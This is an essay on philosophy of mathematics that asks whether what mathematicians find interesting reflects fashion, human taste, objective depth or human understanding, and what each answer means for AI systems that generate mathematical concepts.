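In *Opinion 182*, Zeilberger (2022) attacks the Langlands program, a large web of conjectures that connects number theory with the study of symmetry. Many mathematicians consider it one of their deepest subjects. Zeilberger objects that the logician Jeremy Avigad defended its importance by saying that the elite considers it important, which "seems tautological". He is right if "important" means only that the elite thinks so, and in that case the elite could never be mistaken. But expert opinion can also be evidence of a quality that doesn't depend on the opinion. If most doctors recommend a drug, that is a reason to take it, although their recommendation isn't what makes it work. The social argument requires the stronger claim that importance in mathematics has no basis beyond expert opinion.

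Researchers can measure how far mathematicians agree on what is interesting, but strong agreement could come from shared fashion or from a shared perception of something real. Cases in which mathematicians changed their minds are more useful, because we can ask why they did.

### Three changes of mind

In 1637 René Descartes published a way to turn curves into equations. For example, to find where the line y = x + 1 crosses the circle x² + y² = 25, one can replace y with x + 1 in the circle's equation. This simplifies to x² + x − 12 = 0, so x is 3 or −4, with no drawing needed. Isaac Newton thought such methods were taking mathematics in the wrong direction. He called them "so tedious and entangled as to produce nausea" and claimed that people who used them could not understand what they were doing. According to Quanta Magazine, he had developed an algebraic version of calculus himself but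 refused to publish it until he could present it geometrically.

Later mathematicians accepted algebra largely because of what they could do with it, above all in calculus. Newton could have accepted that reason, since he had relied on algebra in private. But mathematicians seem to have set aside his complaint about understanding more because they got used to algebra than because they refuted him. Working with symbols came to feel like a way of understanding things.

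Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets, which he began in the 1870s, met a more basic objection. Cantor showed that some infinite collections are larger than others. We can pair the whole numbers with the even numbers, 1 with 2, 2 with 4 and so on, so the two collections are the same size. But no list can include every decimal between 0 and 1. For any list of these decimals, we can write a new one that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on, so it is not on the list. Leopold Kronecker, a powerful mathematician in Berlin, rejected the theory because he thought mathematics should admit only what we can construct from whole numbers in finitely many steps.

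In 1900 Hilbert put a question from Cantor's theory first on his list of open problems: is there a collection larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the collection of all decimals? Over the following decades, mathematicians adopted sets as a common language for most of their subject. Kronecker could have denied that this refuted him, because a convenient language may still describe things that don't exist. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen later proved that the standard axioms do not settle Hilbert's question. Zeilberger, who thinks that infinity is a fiction, concludes that the question was stupid. Most mathematicians disagree with him and have good reasons for using infinite sets, but accepting those sets was partly a decision by the community about which objects to allow.

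Optimization, the study of how to make a quantity as large or as small as possible, was once more central to pure mathematics. In the mid-twentieth century, computer-based methods reduced many of its proofs to calculations, and it now belongs mainly to applied mathematics. It lost status even though its theorems were as true and as general as before. Akshay Venkatesh, a winner of the Fields Medal, told Quanta Magazine that the easier a type of problem becomes, the less mathematicians will value it. Alex Davies of DeepMind compared this to high fashion, which moves on once a style reaches the mass market.

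This is the best of the three cases for the social argument, and it makes testing a machine difficult. If mathematicians lose interest in whatever machines do easily, a machine's success could itself make its work uninteresting to them. The loss of interest need not be snobbery, though. Hardly anyone does the same crossword twice, even though no convention forbids it. Concepts may also be less affected than problems. Mathematicians value the definition of a group as much as ever, although undergraduates now learn it in an afternoon.

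New tools can also make mathematics interesting. In 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao started a project on *magmas*, which are collections with any rule for combining two elements into a third. A group is a magma whose rule obeys certain laws. Tao wrote down about 4,700 possible laws and asked, for each pair, whether a magma that obeys one must obey the other, which makes about 22 million questions. He called each law by itself "a boring object". More than 50 people, some of them using AI, answered nearly all the questions within a couple of months, and the pattern of answers became something to study. Earlier mathematicians had no way to see that pattern, so they can hardly be blamed for ignoring these laws.

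Defenders of mathematicians' judgement can say that reversals show mathematicians correcting their own mistakes. That is a fair description of what happened with algebra, but it fits Cantor's case only partly, and in optimization there was no mistake to correct. We also hear about dismissed work mainly when somebody rescued it, as Peano did with Grassmann's algebra. Nobody knows how many good ideas were never rescued, or how many forgotten ideas deserved to be forgotten. The three cases show that interest depends on the tools and rules of the day, though not that it depends only on them, so the verdict of a single decade is weak evidence about a new concept.

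### Concepts chosen for beauty

Even if fashions cancelled out over the centuries, the anthropocentric argument would remain. It can start from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960), in which the physicist Eugene Wigner described mathematics as "skillful operations with concepts and rules invented just for this purpose". He thought that mathematicians would soon run out of interesting theorems if they used only the concepts in their axioms, so they have to invent more. In his view, the world suggests elementary concepts, such as those of basic geometry, but mathematicians devise most of the advanced ones so that they can make ingenious arguments that appeal to "our aesthetic sense".

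Wigner's main example is the *complex numbers*, which combine ordinary numbers with multiples of i, the square root of −1. Sixteenth-century algebraists came across them when solving cubic equations, and people called them "nonsensical", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Applicability of Mathematics in Physics* notes. The equation x³ = 15x + 4 has the ordinary solution 4, since 64 = 60 + 4. The general formula gives this solution as the cube root of 2 + 11i plus the cube root of 2 − 11i. Those cube roots are 2 + i and 2 − i, so the multiples of i cancel and leave 4. This was a practical reason to tolerate i. But according to Wigner, a mathematician who has to justify an interest in complex numbers will point, "with some indignation", to the many beautiful theorems that came from them.

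The philosopher Mark Steiner turned these remarks into a more ambitious argument in *The Applicability of Mathematics as a Philosophical Problem* (1998). Ginammi examines it in a doctoral thesis, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Logic does not separate mathematics from a game such as chess. Mathematicians count a concept as mathematical if it is beautiful or convenient, where "convenient" means that it makes up for our limited ability to calculate.
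2. Beauty and convenience are relative to human beings. Our sense of beauty is a "species-specific preference", and our limits in calculation are our own.
3. The category of mathematics is therefore *anthropocentric*: it gives human beings a special place.
4. Since about 1850, physicists have made fundamental discoveries by relying on mathematical analogies that they could not restate in physical terms, or even on the form of their notation.

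Conclusion: physicists succeeded by treating the universe as if it suited human minds, and it does look "user friendly" to us.

Paul Dirac's work on the electron is one of Steiner's examples of premise 4. Dirac's equation described the electron very well, but it also had solutions with negative energy. Physicists often discard a solution that makes no physical sense, just as a carpenter who gets 3 and −3 for the length of a board ignores the −3. Dirac kept the extra solutions even though he had no physical reason to, and this led to the discovery of antimatter.

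Steiner thinks that our mathematical taste is peculiar to our species, but also that it has been a successful guide to physics. Only the first claim supports dismissing "interesting" as a human quirk. If he is right about both, a machine without that taste would be missing something useful.

Ginammi, following the philosopher Christopher Pincock, objects that premise 1 confuses what makes a concept mathematical with what makes it a *good* mathematical concept. Pincock recalls a mathematician who told a class that Fermat's last theorem was pointless compared with the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. The speaker still counted Fermat's theorem as mathematics but thought it mattered less. G. H. Hardy similarly accepted that a chess problem is "genuine mathematics", though trivial. If beauty only helps mathematicians choose among concepts that are already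 mathematical, premise 3 does not follow. But the dispute over AI is about which concepts are good, since nobody doubts that a machine can write a definition that counts as mathematics. Pincock accepts that beauty matters there, so his objection weakens Steiner's conclusion about physics more than it weakens the anthropocentric view of interestingness.

Premise 2 seems to me too weak to support the argument, because a preference that humans have may not be unique to humans. Steiner defends the premise by arguing that the traditional case for beauty as objective is circular. The Pythagoreans held that beauty rests on mathematical form, but on Steiner's view people use their sense of beauty to decide what counts as mathematical form. This removes one argument for objectivity but doesn't show that other minds would choose differently. We have no other species of mathematician to compare ourselves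 with. AI systems could in time be a partial substitute, but current ones have learned from human texts, so their agreement with us would prove little.

### Why the concepts work in physics

Complex numbers satisfy mathematicians' taste, and they are now close to indispensable in quantum mechanics. If that taste were arbitrary, we would not expect the concepts that satisfy it to be much use in describing nature. Wigner compares physicists to a man with a bunch of keys who has to open several doors and always finds the right key on the first or second try.

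His most striking evidence concerns accuracy. Newton could check his law of gravity only to about 4%, but it proved accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of a percent. In the 1920s, Werner Heisenberg devised rules for calculating some simple problems in quantum mechanics, and Max Born noticed that they matched the rules mathematicians had already worked out for matrices. Franklin (2025) recounts in *Is the "unreasonable effectiveness of mathematics" a miracle that points to God?* that physicists then applied matrix mathematics to helium, where Heisenberg's original rules had no meaning. The result agreed with measurements to within one part in ten million, which was the accuracy of the measurements themselves. Physicists may well use whatever mathematics they happen to know, but that would not explain why the predictions were right.

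The origins of mathematics may make its fit with the physical world less surprising. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus largely to answer physical questions, so it is not surprising that it answers them. In a 1947 essay quoted in *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* (Woit, 2022), John von Neumann held that mathematical ideas begin in experience, even if the genealogy is "sometimes long and obscure". If so, later concepts may have inherited some of their usefulness from those beginnings.

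Selection could explain more of it. The philosopher Peter Simons, whom Ginammi quotes, objects that Steiner considers only the successes. Thousands of mathematicians have developed concepts without regard to their uses, so some were bound to be useful in physics. *Just How Unreasonable is the Effectiveness of Mathematics?*, a book chapter that answers Steiner, also appeals to the variety of available structures, but it acknowledges the objection that mathematics is too "rigid" for physicists simply to pick a structure that fits. To judge how much selection explains, we would need to know whether the concepts mathematicians prize find uses in physics more often than the ones they consider dull. We can't learn this from Wigner's examples because they are all successes.

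Zeilberger's other explanation is that scientists discovered or rediscovered the mathematics they needed, as Heisenberg did with matrices. But this makes the puzzle harder, because if physicists trying to explain atoms and mathematicians looking for good theorems arrived independently at the same concept, the mathematicians' taste probably reflected more than convention. Group theory is a similar case. Zeilberger calls the question of solving the quintic in radicals "very stupid" because people chose the permitted operations arbitrarily, though he admits that it led to group theory, which he calls "not quite as stupid". Group theory is now central to particle physics, and it is hard to believe that convention explains its usefulness there, even if convention explains why Galois's question was asked.

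Franklin sees no mystery in the fit between mathematics and the physical world, because he thinks mathematics studies real aspects of that world, including necessities that any physical thing must obey. If he is right, this weakens the anthropocentric argument, because the more a concept's success depends on the world, the less plausible it is that mathematicians value the concept only because of how their minds work.

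### Zeilberger's mathematics for machines

Zeilberger draws the most radical conclusions from the anthropocentric argument. In a 1999 opinion quoted in *Software for enumerative and analytic combinatorics* (2016), he urged mathematicians to stop proving theorems and start teaching computers what they know, to ease the transition from "human-centric" to "machine-centric" mathematics. In *Opinion 100* (2009), he called the belief that people are intrinsically better at mathematics "human supremacy". He conceded that he could not disprove it, but he found all the arguments for it flawed and expected computers to surpass people completely within two hundred years. By June 2026 he had become more impatient, and hoped in another opinion that computers would refuse to waste time on "statements of interest to humans".

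His reason, given in the 2017 essay, is that mathematics is the way it is because people developed it without computers. He suggests that it might be good to start again without looking at what they did. The new mathematics would aim at knowledge rather than understanding, accept overwhelming evidence in place of proof, and do without infinity.

Zeilberger also gives an example of human taste going wrong. In a brain-imaging experiment, mathematicians ranked sixty famous equations by beauty. Euler's equation, e^(iπ) + 1 = 0, came first, and a formula by Srinivasa Ramanujan for 1/π came last. Ramanujan's formula is an infinite sum full of strange-looking numbers such as 1103 and 26390, but its first term gives π as 3.1415927, and each further term adds about eight correct digits. Zeilberger considers it a deep result and Euler's equation "an utter triviality", because one can *define* π as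 the smallest positive number x for which e^(ix) equals −1.

The point about Ramanujan's formula is good, since anybody can check how fast it works, and a list of numbers that looks ugly to us might not look ugly to a machine. The point about Euler's equation is less convincing. If we define π in Zeilberger's way, we still have to prove that this number is half the circumference of a circle of radius 1. That theorem would then contain the surprising link between circles and exponentials, and mathematicians could admire it instead.

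Zeilberger also relies on taste. He finds theorems most beautiful when their statements are short but even their shortest proofs are very long. One example is the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. He often speaks of how results look "in the eyes of God", but he does not explain why being a machine would lead a machine to share his preferences. AI systems have not so far refused to work on human questions, and their best-known results of 2026 are answers to such questions.

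### Taste as a way of managing complexity

A commenter on Woit's post suggested, more modestly, that "taste" in mathematics is a euphemism for managing complexity. The commenter argued that people value abstraction because they cannot keep many details in mind, and that machines might not have this problem, at least at first. Daniel Litt's experience supports part of this. He told Quanta Magazine that working with AI had made him realize how much of what he considered difficult depends on working memory and knowledge rather than creativity. If mathematicians admire difficult work, some of their admiration may be for overcoming a limit that machines don't share.

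Zeilberger's proposal to abolish infinity is an example. In ordinary calculus, one finds the rate of change of x² by dividing the difference between its values at x and x + h by h, then letting h shrink to zero, which gives 2x. Zeilberger would keep h as a very small fixed quantity, which gives 2x + h. He admits that this makes the formulas messier. For a product of two functions, the ordinary rule has two terms and his has three. For twenty functions, the ordinary rule has 20 terms and his has 1,048,575 when fully written out. On this view, people let h shrink to zero partly to get rid of terms they don't want to deal with, and a machine might not need to.

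But a machine would also benefit from not having to carry a million terms. It could leave the product unexpanded, but then it too would be managing complexity. The Mathlib entry mentioned above runs to 10¹⁰⁴ symbols when written without its definitions. Reading it at a trillion symbols a second would take about 10⁹² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Any mathematician, human or not, therefore needs concepts that make mathematics shorter to write.

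The difference between people and machines would then be one of degree. If a new concept replaces a thousand separate cases with one argument, people will be grateful for it, but a machine may be able to check the cases more easily. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976 by having a computer do roughly this kind of checking. Another commenter on Woit's post, who had written a book about the theorem, pointed out that decades of human ideas had gone into choosing the cases. People and machines might agree about concepts that save an enormous amount of work, such as the concept of a group, and disagree about those that save only a little. This is a guess, but it suggests that the best human concepts are the least likely to be just products of human weakness.

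### What a machine's failure would prove

If AI systems keep producing concepts that mathematicians find dull, that would not be enough to establish a hard limit on AI. On the social argument, a machine's concept might become interesting only after new tools or a new generation of readers arrive, as the concept of a group did. The anthropocentric argument adds that even concepts that stay dull to us for a long time might suit minds with more memory than ours.

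An AI's failure to meet a human standard could still be evidence about its abilities. French vocabulary is a convention, and a brilliant person may not know a word of it. But if someone has read a whole library of French books and still cannot write a decent French sentence, we can reasonably conclude that they are bad at learning French. Language models have read a great deal of mathematics, including many remarks about which results are deep or beautiful. If they still cannot meet mathematicians' standard, the fact that the standard is human is a poor excuse. They might lack a grasp of human taste rather than the ability to originate concepts, but that would be a real inability, and it would matter to anyone who wanted them to do mathematics for people.

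Neither argument gives any reason to think that AI can originate good concepts. Doubts about the judges weaken the evidence for premise 4 of the case for a hard limit, but it could still be true. To show that people were overlooking a machine's good concepts, somebody would have to produce one and say what it was good for. Peter Shor, a mathematician known for his work on quantum computing, proposed one way to check this in the discussion under Woit's post. He said almost the only sure sign of a worthwhile line of research is that its results turn out to be useful in another field. A machine's concept could pass that check even if every mathematician found it ugly.

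## The argument that interest tracks real features of mathematics

Shor's check assumes that usefulness in another field is evidence of more than the taste of the people who did the work. People who think that interest tracks real features of mathematics accept this assumption. They believe that some concepts connect or simplify far more mathematics than others, whether or not anyone has noticed, and that good judges tend to notice them. A whole community can still overlook a good idea, as mathematicians did with Grassmann's algebra, but on this view the community has made a mistake.

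### Invention as choice

In *Mathematical Creation*, the English version of his 1908 essay *L'Invention Mathématique*, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré pointed out that anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical objects, but that there are infinitely many and most are "absolutely without interest". Creating mathematics means making the few useful ones, so "invention is discernment, choice". He added that most useless combinations never enter the inventor's mind. The inventor can't look through them all, as a shopper looks through samples, because a lifetime would be too short.

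Poincaré thought the most fertile combinations of ideas often join distant subjects, and that a sense of beauty picks them out. His best-known example is his own realization, as he stepped onto a bus, that the transformations he had used to define a new class of functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. This sense of beauty does not detect truth. He noticed that when one of his sudden ideas turned out to be wrong, it would nearly always have been elegant if true.

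Poincaré explained the link between beauty and usefulness by saying that an elegant arrangement lets the mind take in the whole without losing the details. But this makes beauty partly a matter of what suits human minds, so a defender of the anthropocentric argument could also cite him. His essay is good evidence that mathematicians must select, but weaker evidence that they select for something independent of themselves.

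In *A Mathematician's Apology*, Hardy (1940) treats seriousness as a property of the mathematics itself. He calls a theorem *serious* if the ideas it connects are significant, and an idea *significant* if it can be linked "in a natural and illuminating way" with a large body of other mathematical ideas. One of his examples of a fact that isn't serious is that 153, 370, 371 and 407 are the only numbers greater than 1 that equal the sum of the cubes of their digits (153 = 1³ + 5³ + 3³, for example). This is partly a fact about how we write numbers. In base eight, 153 is written as 231, and 2³ + 3³ + 1³ is only 36. Whether a number is prime doesn't depend on notation. Independence from notation isn't enough to make a property interesting, though, since leaving remainder 3 on division by 17 doesn't depend on notation either.

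Hardy thought that a significant idea needs *generality* and *depth*. A general idea is one that mathematicians can use in many constructions and proofs. He pictured mathematical ideas in layers, with the deeper ones lower down. He considered the idea of an irrational number deeper than that of a whole number, so he ranked the proof that √2 is irrational as deeper than Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Hardy distinguished depth from difficulty. He thought the ideas behind Pythagoras's theorem were quite deep, although no mathematician would now find them hard, and that many theorems about whole-number solutions of equations were superficial but hard to prove.

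However, Hardy admitted that his analysis was unlikely to be very valuable, and said that people learn to recognize significant ideas only by spending years among them. A sceptic will suspect that those years create a preference for certain ideas instead of teaching people to see which ones are significant. "Illuminating" is also an awkward name for an objective quality, because something has to be illuminating to somebody.

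### Deep concepts and fruitful definitions

The philosopher Penelope Maddy argues in *Defending the Axioms* (2011) that mathematical depth is objective and should guide how mathematicians choose the axioms of set theory. She uses "depth" loosely for what people also call fruitfulness or importance. In her view, no amount of enthusiasm, from one person or a whole community, can make a shallow concept deep. Her view does not rest on the existence of mathematical objects, so someone who believes that sets exist and someone who doesn't can accept the same facts about depth.

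The concept of a group suggests what kind of mathematical fact interest might track. By Lagrange's theorem, the size of a finite group is divisible by the size of any group it contains, so a group with five members cannot contain one with two. The proof relies on the law that (ab)c = a(bc). Suppose the definition drops this law but still requires an element that leaves every element unchanged when multiplied by it, and a solution to every equation of the form ax = b or xa = b. The theorem then fails, because there is a five-member system in which two of the members form a smaller system. It would fail under this weaker definition even if mathematicians had never chosen to study groups.

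A fact of this kind shows only that a definition serves some purpose. Maddy adds that a mathematical aim is good only if pursuing it helps people grasp what is deep. Her opponents can reply that an aim looks shallow when it leads to nothing mathematicians care about. This is the central disagreement, and examples of successful definitions can't settle it alone, because both sides can explain the success.

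Jamie Tappenden's *Mathematical Concepts: Fruitfulness and Naturalness* (2008) makes the objective view more plausible by studying a definition that looks arbitrary. For a prime p above 2, the *Legendre symbol* of a whole number n takes one of three values:

- 0 if p divides n;
- 1 if p does not divide n, but n leaves the same remainder as some square number on division by p;
- −1 otherwise.

This definition looks almost as contrived as that of a plinth number, but the symbol of a product always equals the product of the symbols. With p = 7, for example, 3 and 5 both have the symbol −1, and their product, 15, has the symbol 1. The symbol also gives a short statement of quadratic reciprocity, a law proved by Gauss that relates how one prime behaves with respect to another to how the second behaves with respect to the first. Number theorists later found that the symbol is a special case of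 a much more general construction involving Galois groups. Tappenden argues that people discovered the definition was natural by proving theorems, and could not have made it natural by agreeing to call it so.

Mathematicians can also discover that a familiar definition was the wrong one to generalize. Students learn that a prime is a whole number above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. If such a number divides a product, it also divides one of the factors. These two properties always go together for ordinary whole numbers, but not for numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers. For example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The number 2 cannot be broken down further, yet it divides the second product without dividing either factor. These numbers made it necessary to distinguish the two properties, and mathematicians chose to use "prime" for the one about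 products because it guarantees unique factorization.

Histories like these are consistent with Gangloff's finding that mathematicians value definitions for their use. But mathematicians could use plinth numbers in many theorems too. A fruitful definition has to lead to important theorems, so we need a way to recognize importance that doesn't rely on the opinion we are trying to justify.

### Is depth one thing?

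In 2015 *Philosophia Mathematica* published a special issue on mathematical depth, and its contributors did not agree on what depth is. John Stillwell distinguished theorems that took many generations to prove from theorems that support large theories, and suggested that logic might provide a third way to rank theorems. Alasdair Urquhart considered measuring depth by the shape of a proof, including how much it branches. Jeremy Gray traced mathematicians' use of the word "deep" to Gauss's number theory and found that Gauss's successors agreed about which parts of it were deep.

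Andrew Arana examined Szemerédi's theorem, which many mathematicians consider deep. According to the theorem, any collection containing a fixed share of the whole numbers, however small, must contain evenly spaced runs of every length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23. Arana compared four types of account of mathematical depth. A theorem could be deep because of how people arrived at it, what its proofs require, what follows from it, or the order it reveals in apparent disorder.

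Each of these accounts of depth is hard to reconcile with a simple belief that depth is objective. Szemerédi proved his theorem in 1975 with an intricate combinatorial argument, and two years later Hillel Furstenberg gave a quite different proof using dynamical systems. If depth lies in what the proof requires, either the theorem's depth changed in 1977 or it depends on the least demanding proof, which people may never find. If depth lies in the theorem's consequences, people learn more about it as they draw them, but they still have to decide which consequences matter. If depth lies in finding order in apparent disorder, it depends on the observer, because what looks disordered to one person may not to another.

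These doubts do not show that depth is subjective. Health also has several components, and doctors can measure each of them, but to say that one person is healthier than another, we may have to decide how much eyesight matters compared with stamina. If depth is similar, two mathematicians could agree on all the facts about two concepts and still rank them differently without either being wrong.

### What a definition saves

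Formal measures are meant to avoid judgments of importance by counting something else, usually symbols or steps of proof. Suppose a condition takes 40 symbols to write and a text uses it 20 times. Writing it out each time takes 800 symbols. Defining a name for it takes 65: 40 for the condition, 5 for the words that introduce the name, and 1 for each of the 20 uses. The definition therefore saves 735 symbols. If the text uses the condition only once, the definition makes the text longer, because it takes 46 symbols instead of 40.

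The same calculation works for a whole library. To rate a proposed concept, Barkeshli and colleagues describe a score that other researchers had used in writing programs. The score is the size of the original library, minus the size of the new definition and the size of the library rewritten to use it. In the example, this is 800 − 45 − 20 = 735.

*Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) says that a new symbol is already useful for compression if it appears more than once. This is true in the example, where using the condition twice costs 80 symbols without the definition and 47 with it. But it can fail for shorter conditions. Using a 6-symbol condition twice costs 12 symbols without a definition and 13 with one.

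Concepts make mathematics short enough to write, and Asvin G. argues in *The Second Machine Turn* (2025) that they also make long proofs possible to find. If each step of a 20-step proof offers 100 choices, there are 10⁴⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try. A concept can replace a long stretch of the search with one step. For instance, adding up the areas of a thousand thin rectangles gives about 0.3338 for the area under the curve y = x² between 0 and 1. The fundamental theorem of calculus gives exactly 1/3 by evaluating x³/3 at two points. The argument doesn't show that every mind would need the same concepts we do.

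### Interest as learning to compress

Saving symbols is not quite the same as being interesting. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes that data are interesting to an observer while the observer is learning to describe them more briefly. Let h be everything the observer has seen so far, and let C(p, h) be the length in bits of h when the observer uses the method of description p. If the method improves from p(old) to p(new), then

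interest = C(p(old), h) − C(p(new), h).

Both terms refer to the same data, so the formula measures what the observer has learned and not how much has happened.

For example, writing out the first thousand square numbers takes 5,543 digits. Somebody who notices the pattern can write "squares of the numbers from 1 to 1000" instead, which has 37 characters. Counting characters instead of bits, the interest at that moment is the saving, about 5,500. The next day the description gets no shorter, so the interest is zero. A list of random digits never becomes interesting because no pattern shortens it, and a list of a thousand zeros stops being interesting almost at once. Schmidhuber's earliest versions of the idea rewarded a machine for prediction errors. He later rewarded improvement in prediction instead, because a machine that seeks errors may never stop watching random noise.

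Schmidhuber's formula explains curiosity well but lasting value poorly. An expert who has used groups for thirty years may have nothing left to learn from the definition of a group and still consider it one of the best in mathematics. Schmidhuber says that an objective theory of good art "must take the subjective observer as a parameter", and he treats pure mathematics as the same kind of activity, so he does not claim to have found a quality that belongs to data alone.

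Bengio and Whitammer replace the observer's past with the whole set of provable statements. They hypothesize that a new theorem is useful to the extent that, when added to the theorems already known, it helps a small library summarize that set. A library summarizes the set well if many provable statements can be derived from it in a few steps. The theorem that the first n odd numbers add up to n² helps in a small way, because infinitely many facts, such as 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, follow from it in one step. Joining a hundred known theorems with "and" doesn't help, because the result is about as long as the hundred theorems. An ugly variant of a known theorem doesn't help either, because it makes the library longer without making any statement easier to derive.

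They hope that a measure like this could train an AI mathematician without people having to label what is interesting. But most provable statements are junk, like the endless ones that Barkeshli and colleagues form by joining two statements with "and", so a library that summarized all provable statements equally well would be mostly about junk. Somebody has to decide which statements count for more. Bengio and Whitammer suggest using part of Mathlib, or problems that people have chosen for teaching, for a related test of how well a system predicts which statements are provable. This is sensible, but it reintroduces human selection.

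Barkeshli and colleagues propose measuring single theorems by their *efficiency*, which is the total length of the statements in the simplest proof divided by the length of the theorem itself. Fermat's last theorem would score very highly because it takes one line to state and an enormous amount of mathematics to prove. Anyone who can quote the theorem avoids all that work, but efficiency does not account for how often anyone needs to quote it.

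### A model of human mathematics

Aksenov and colleagues argue that the mathematics people value differs from the rest in that layers of definitions can shorten it. They compare two simple models, in which a piece of mathematics is a string of basic symbols and a definition is a name for a shorter string.

In one model, only the number of symbols matters, not their order. In the simplest case, counting with strokes, 999,999 takes 999,999 strokes. With names for ten, a hundred, a thousand, ten thousand and a hundred thousand, it takes nine symbols of each of six kinds, or 54. Each additional name multiplies the range by ten, so very few names are enough to write large numbers briefly. In the other model, order matters and no two strings are equivalent. Two letters give about 10³⁰ strings of length 100, and a modest supply of names can shorten only a tiny share of them. Aksenov and colleagues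 prove that if the number of names of each length grows only polynomially, some strings of every size cannot be shortened by more than a fixed factor.

They then measured more than 460,000 entries in Mathlib, some of them about 300 layers of definition above the basic terms. At nearly every depth, an entry as people write it is typically about 50 to 120 tokens, or units of code, long. Its length with all definitions expanded roughly doubles with each layer. This matches the counting model much better than the model in which order matters. They conclude that human mathematics is unusually compressible, and expect many other valid deductions to resist compression. For example, proving that a large, patternless logical formula can never be true probably requires going through an enormous number of cases, and no definition would help.

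The measurements don't separate good definitions from bad ones. Let A₁ stand for "7 is prime and 2 + 2 = 4", let A₂ stand for "A₁ and A₁", let A₃ stand for "A₂ and A₂", and so on. Each definition after the first is three words long, but its expanded length is roughly double that of the one before. This worthless library has the same growth pattern as Mathlib. Compressibility may therefore be necessary for people to find long mathematics interesting, but it is not sufficient.

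Aksenov and colleagues see a version of this problem in their own measures of interest. One measure divides an entry's expanded length by its written length, and they warn that it could lead a machine to pursue abstraction for its own sake. Another divides the length of a proof by the length of the statement. This ratio is huge for the theorem that a certain formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols, where k is an enormous number with a short description. The theorem is short to state, but any proof of it within the system must have at least about √k symbols. There is one such theorem for every k, and few people would find each of them interesting.

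Their remedy resembles Google's PageRank, which ranks a web page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. A result would rank higher if other highly ranked results depended on it. This is close to Hardy's idea of significance and is probably an improvement, but a ranking within a library can reflect only the mathematics people have put in it. They left for later work a systematic comparison with human judgements of what is interesting.

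### Whose savings?

The number 735 looks objective, and in one sense it is. Anyone who accepts the text, the language and the costs will get the same answer. But each of these can change:

| Case | Cost without the definition | Cost with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 uses | 800 | 65 | 735 |
| 1 use | 40 | 46 | −6 |
| 20 uses, where existing terms already express the condition in 3 symbols | 60 | 28 | 32 |
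| 20 uses, where learning the name costs as much as 740 symbols instead of 5 | 800 | 800 | 0 |

In the third case, most of the saving disappears because an earlier mathematician has introduced a related concept or the language already has convenient terms. The fourth case represents a reader who finds new terminology very tiring. A machine with an excellent memory might need almost no effort to remember each name, and so prefer thousands of small definitions that would exhaust a person. Barkeshli and colleagues expect different reasoners to find different abstractions useful, and suggest that a superhuman AI might be satisfied with a two-page explanation of the proof of Fermat's last theorem.

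The number of uses is no more neutral. A long treatise on plinth numbers would use "plinth number" hundreds of times, so the definition would save thousands of symbols. This shows that the concept is good for that treatise, but not that the treatise was worth writing. A formal measure can therefore be parochial even if it doesn't include anyone's opinion, because people relied on their opinions to decide what went into the library.

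The standard reply to the objection that compression depends on the choice of language is a basic theorem. It states that the shortest possible descriptions in two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. If the translator takes 10,000 symbols, that amount is negligible for a library of a billion symbols but large compared with the 735 symbols that one definition might save. The reply therefore works best for large frameworks and badly for the single concepts that mathematicians usually have to judge. It also does not apply to proofs, because, as Barkeshli and colleagues note, replacing one formal system with another can lengthen some proofs by more than any computable bound.

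Still, something that depends on an observer can be a matter of fact. Whether grass is nutritious depends on the animal, but a person who believes it is nutritious for humans is wrong. Likewise, how much a concept saves a given mathematician, with a given library and memory, is a fact that the mathematician could get wrong. This supports a modest version of the view, in which interest tracks real relations between mathematics and those who do it. The stronger version requires concepts that bring large savings across many languages, libraries and kinds of mind. The concept of a group is a plausible candidate, because it has been useful in subjects that developed for different reasons. Nobody has yet shown that most of what mathematicians find interesting is like this.

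### What follows for AI

If mathematicians detect a real feature by some ordinary process in their brains, then interest is no barrier in principle for a machine. One could object that people have an insight into mathematics that no machine could share, but neither Hardy's nor Maddy's account of depth requires that additional claim. The modest version has the same consequence, since a machine could start from human memory and the existing literature and estimate what would interest us.

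With a reliable measure, developers could also reward a model for a good definition before it had solved anything. Researchers have built systems on several of these measures, but Barkeshli and colleagues say that how to assign credit for new abstractions is an open problem. They also consider the possibility that nothing in the structure of mathematics distinguishes the part that people value. Mathematics would then be more like art or engineering, and they think an AI would first have to understand people, perhaps through experience of the physical world.

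Even with a perfect measure, a machine would have to find concepts that score well. Barkeshli and colleagues guess that the time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the library and exponentially with the size of the concept. If the time doubled with each unit of size and the library had a million entries, a concept of size 10 would take about a billion steps and one of size 40 about a billion billion. Building concepts in layers makes the search easier, because a powerful concept may have a short definition in terms of the layer below. The definition of a group is a few lines long, so its size alone can't explain why nobody wrote it down sooner.

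## The argument that human understanding is the purpose of mathematics

Suppose a machine had a perfect measure of mathematical depth and used it to fill a library with deep concepts that no person could follow. If interest tracks real features of mathematics, the library would be a great achievement. Other writers would say the library achieved very little, because mathematics exists to help people understand and nobody would understand anything better. For them, judging mathematics by human interest is no more biased than judging medicine by patients' health.

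### Thurston's question

The best-known statement of this view is William Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982, thought that people who ask how mathematicians prove theorems have already assumed that progress consists of theorems. He preferred to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He noted that people who are new to computers may print out the first 10,000 primes and then find they have no use for the list, because they wanted to understand something. He thought the four colour theorem caused controversy because people wanted a proof they could understand, even though they knew the theorem was true, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about Appel and Haken's computation.

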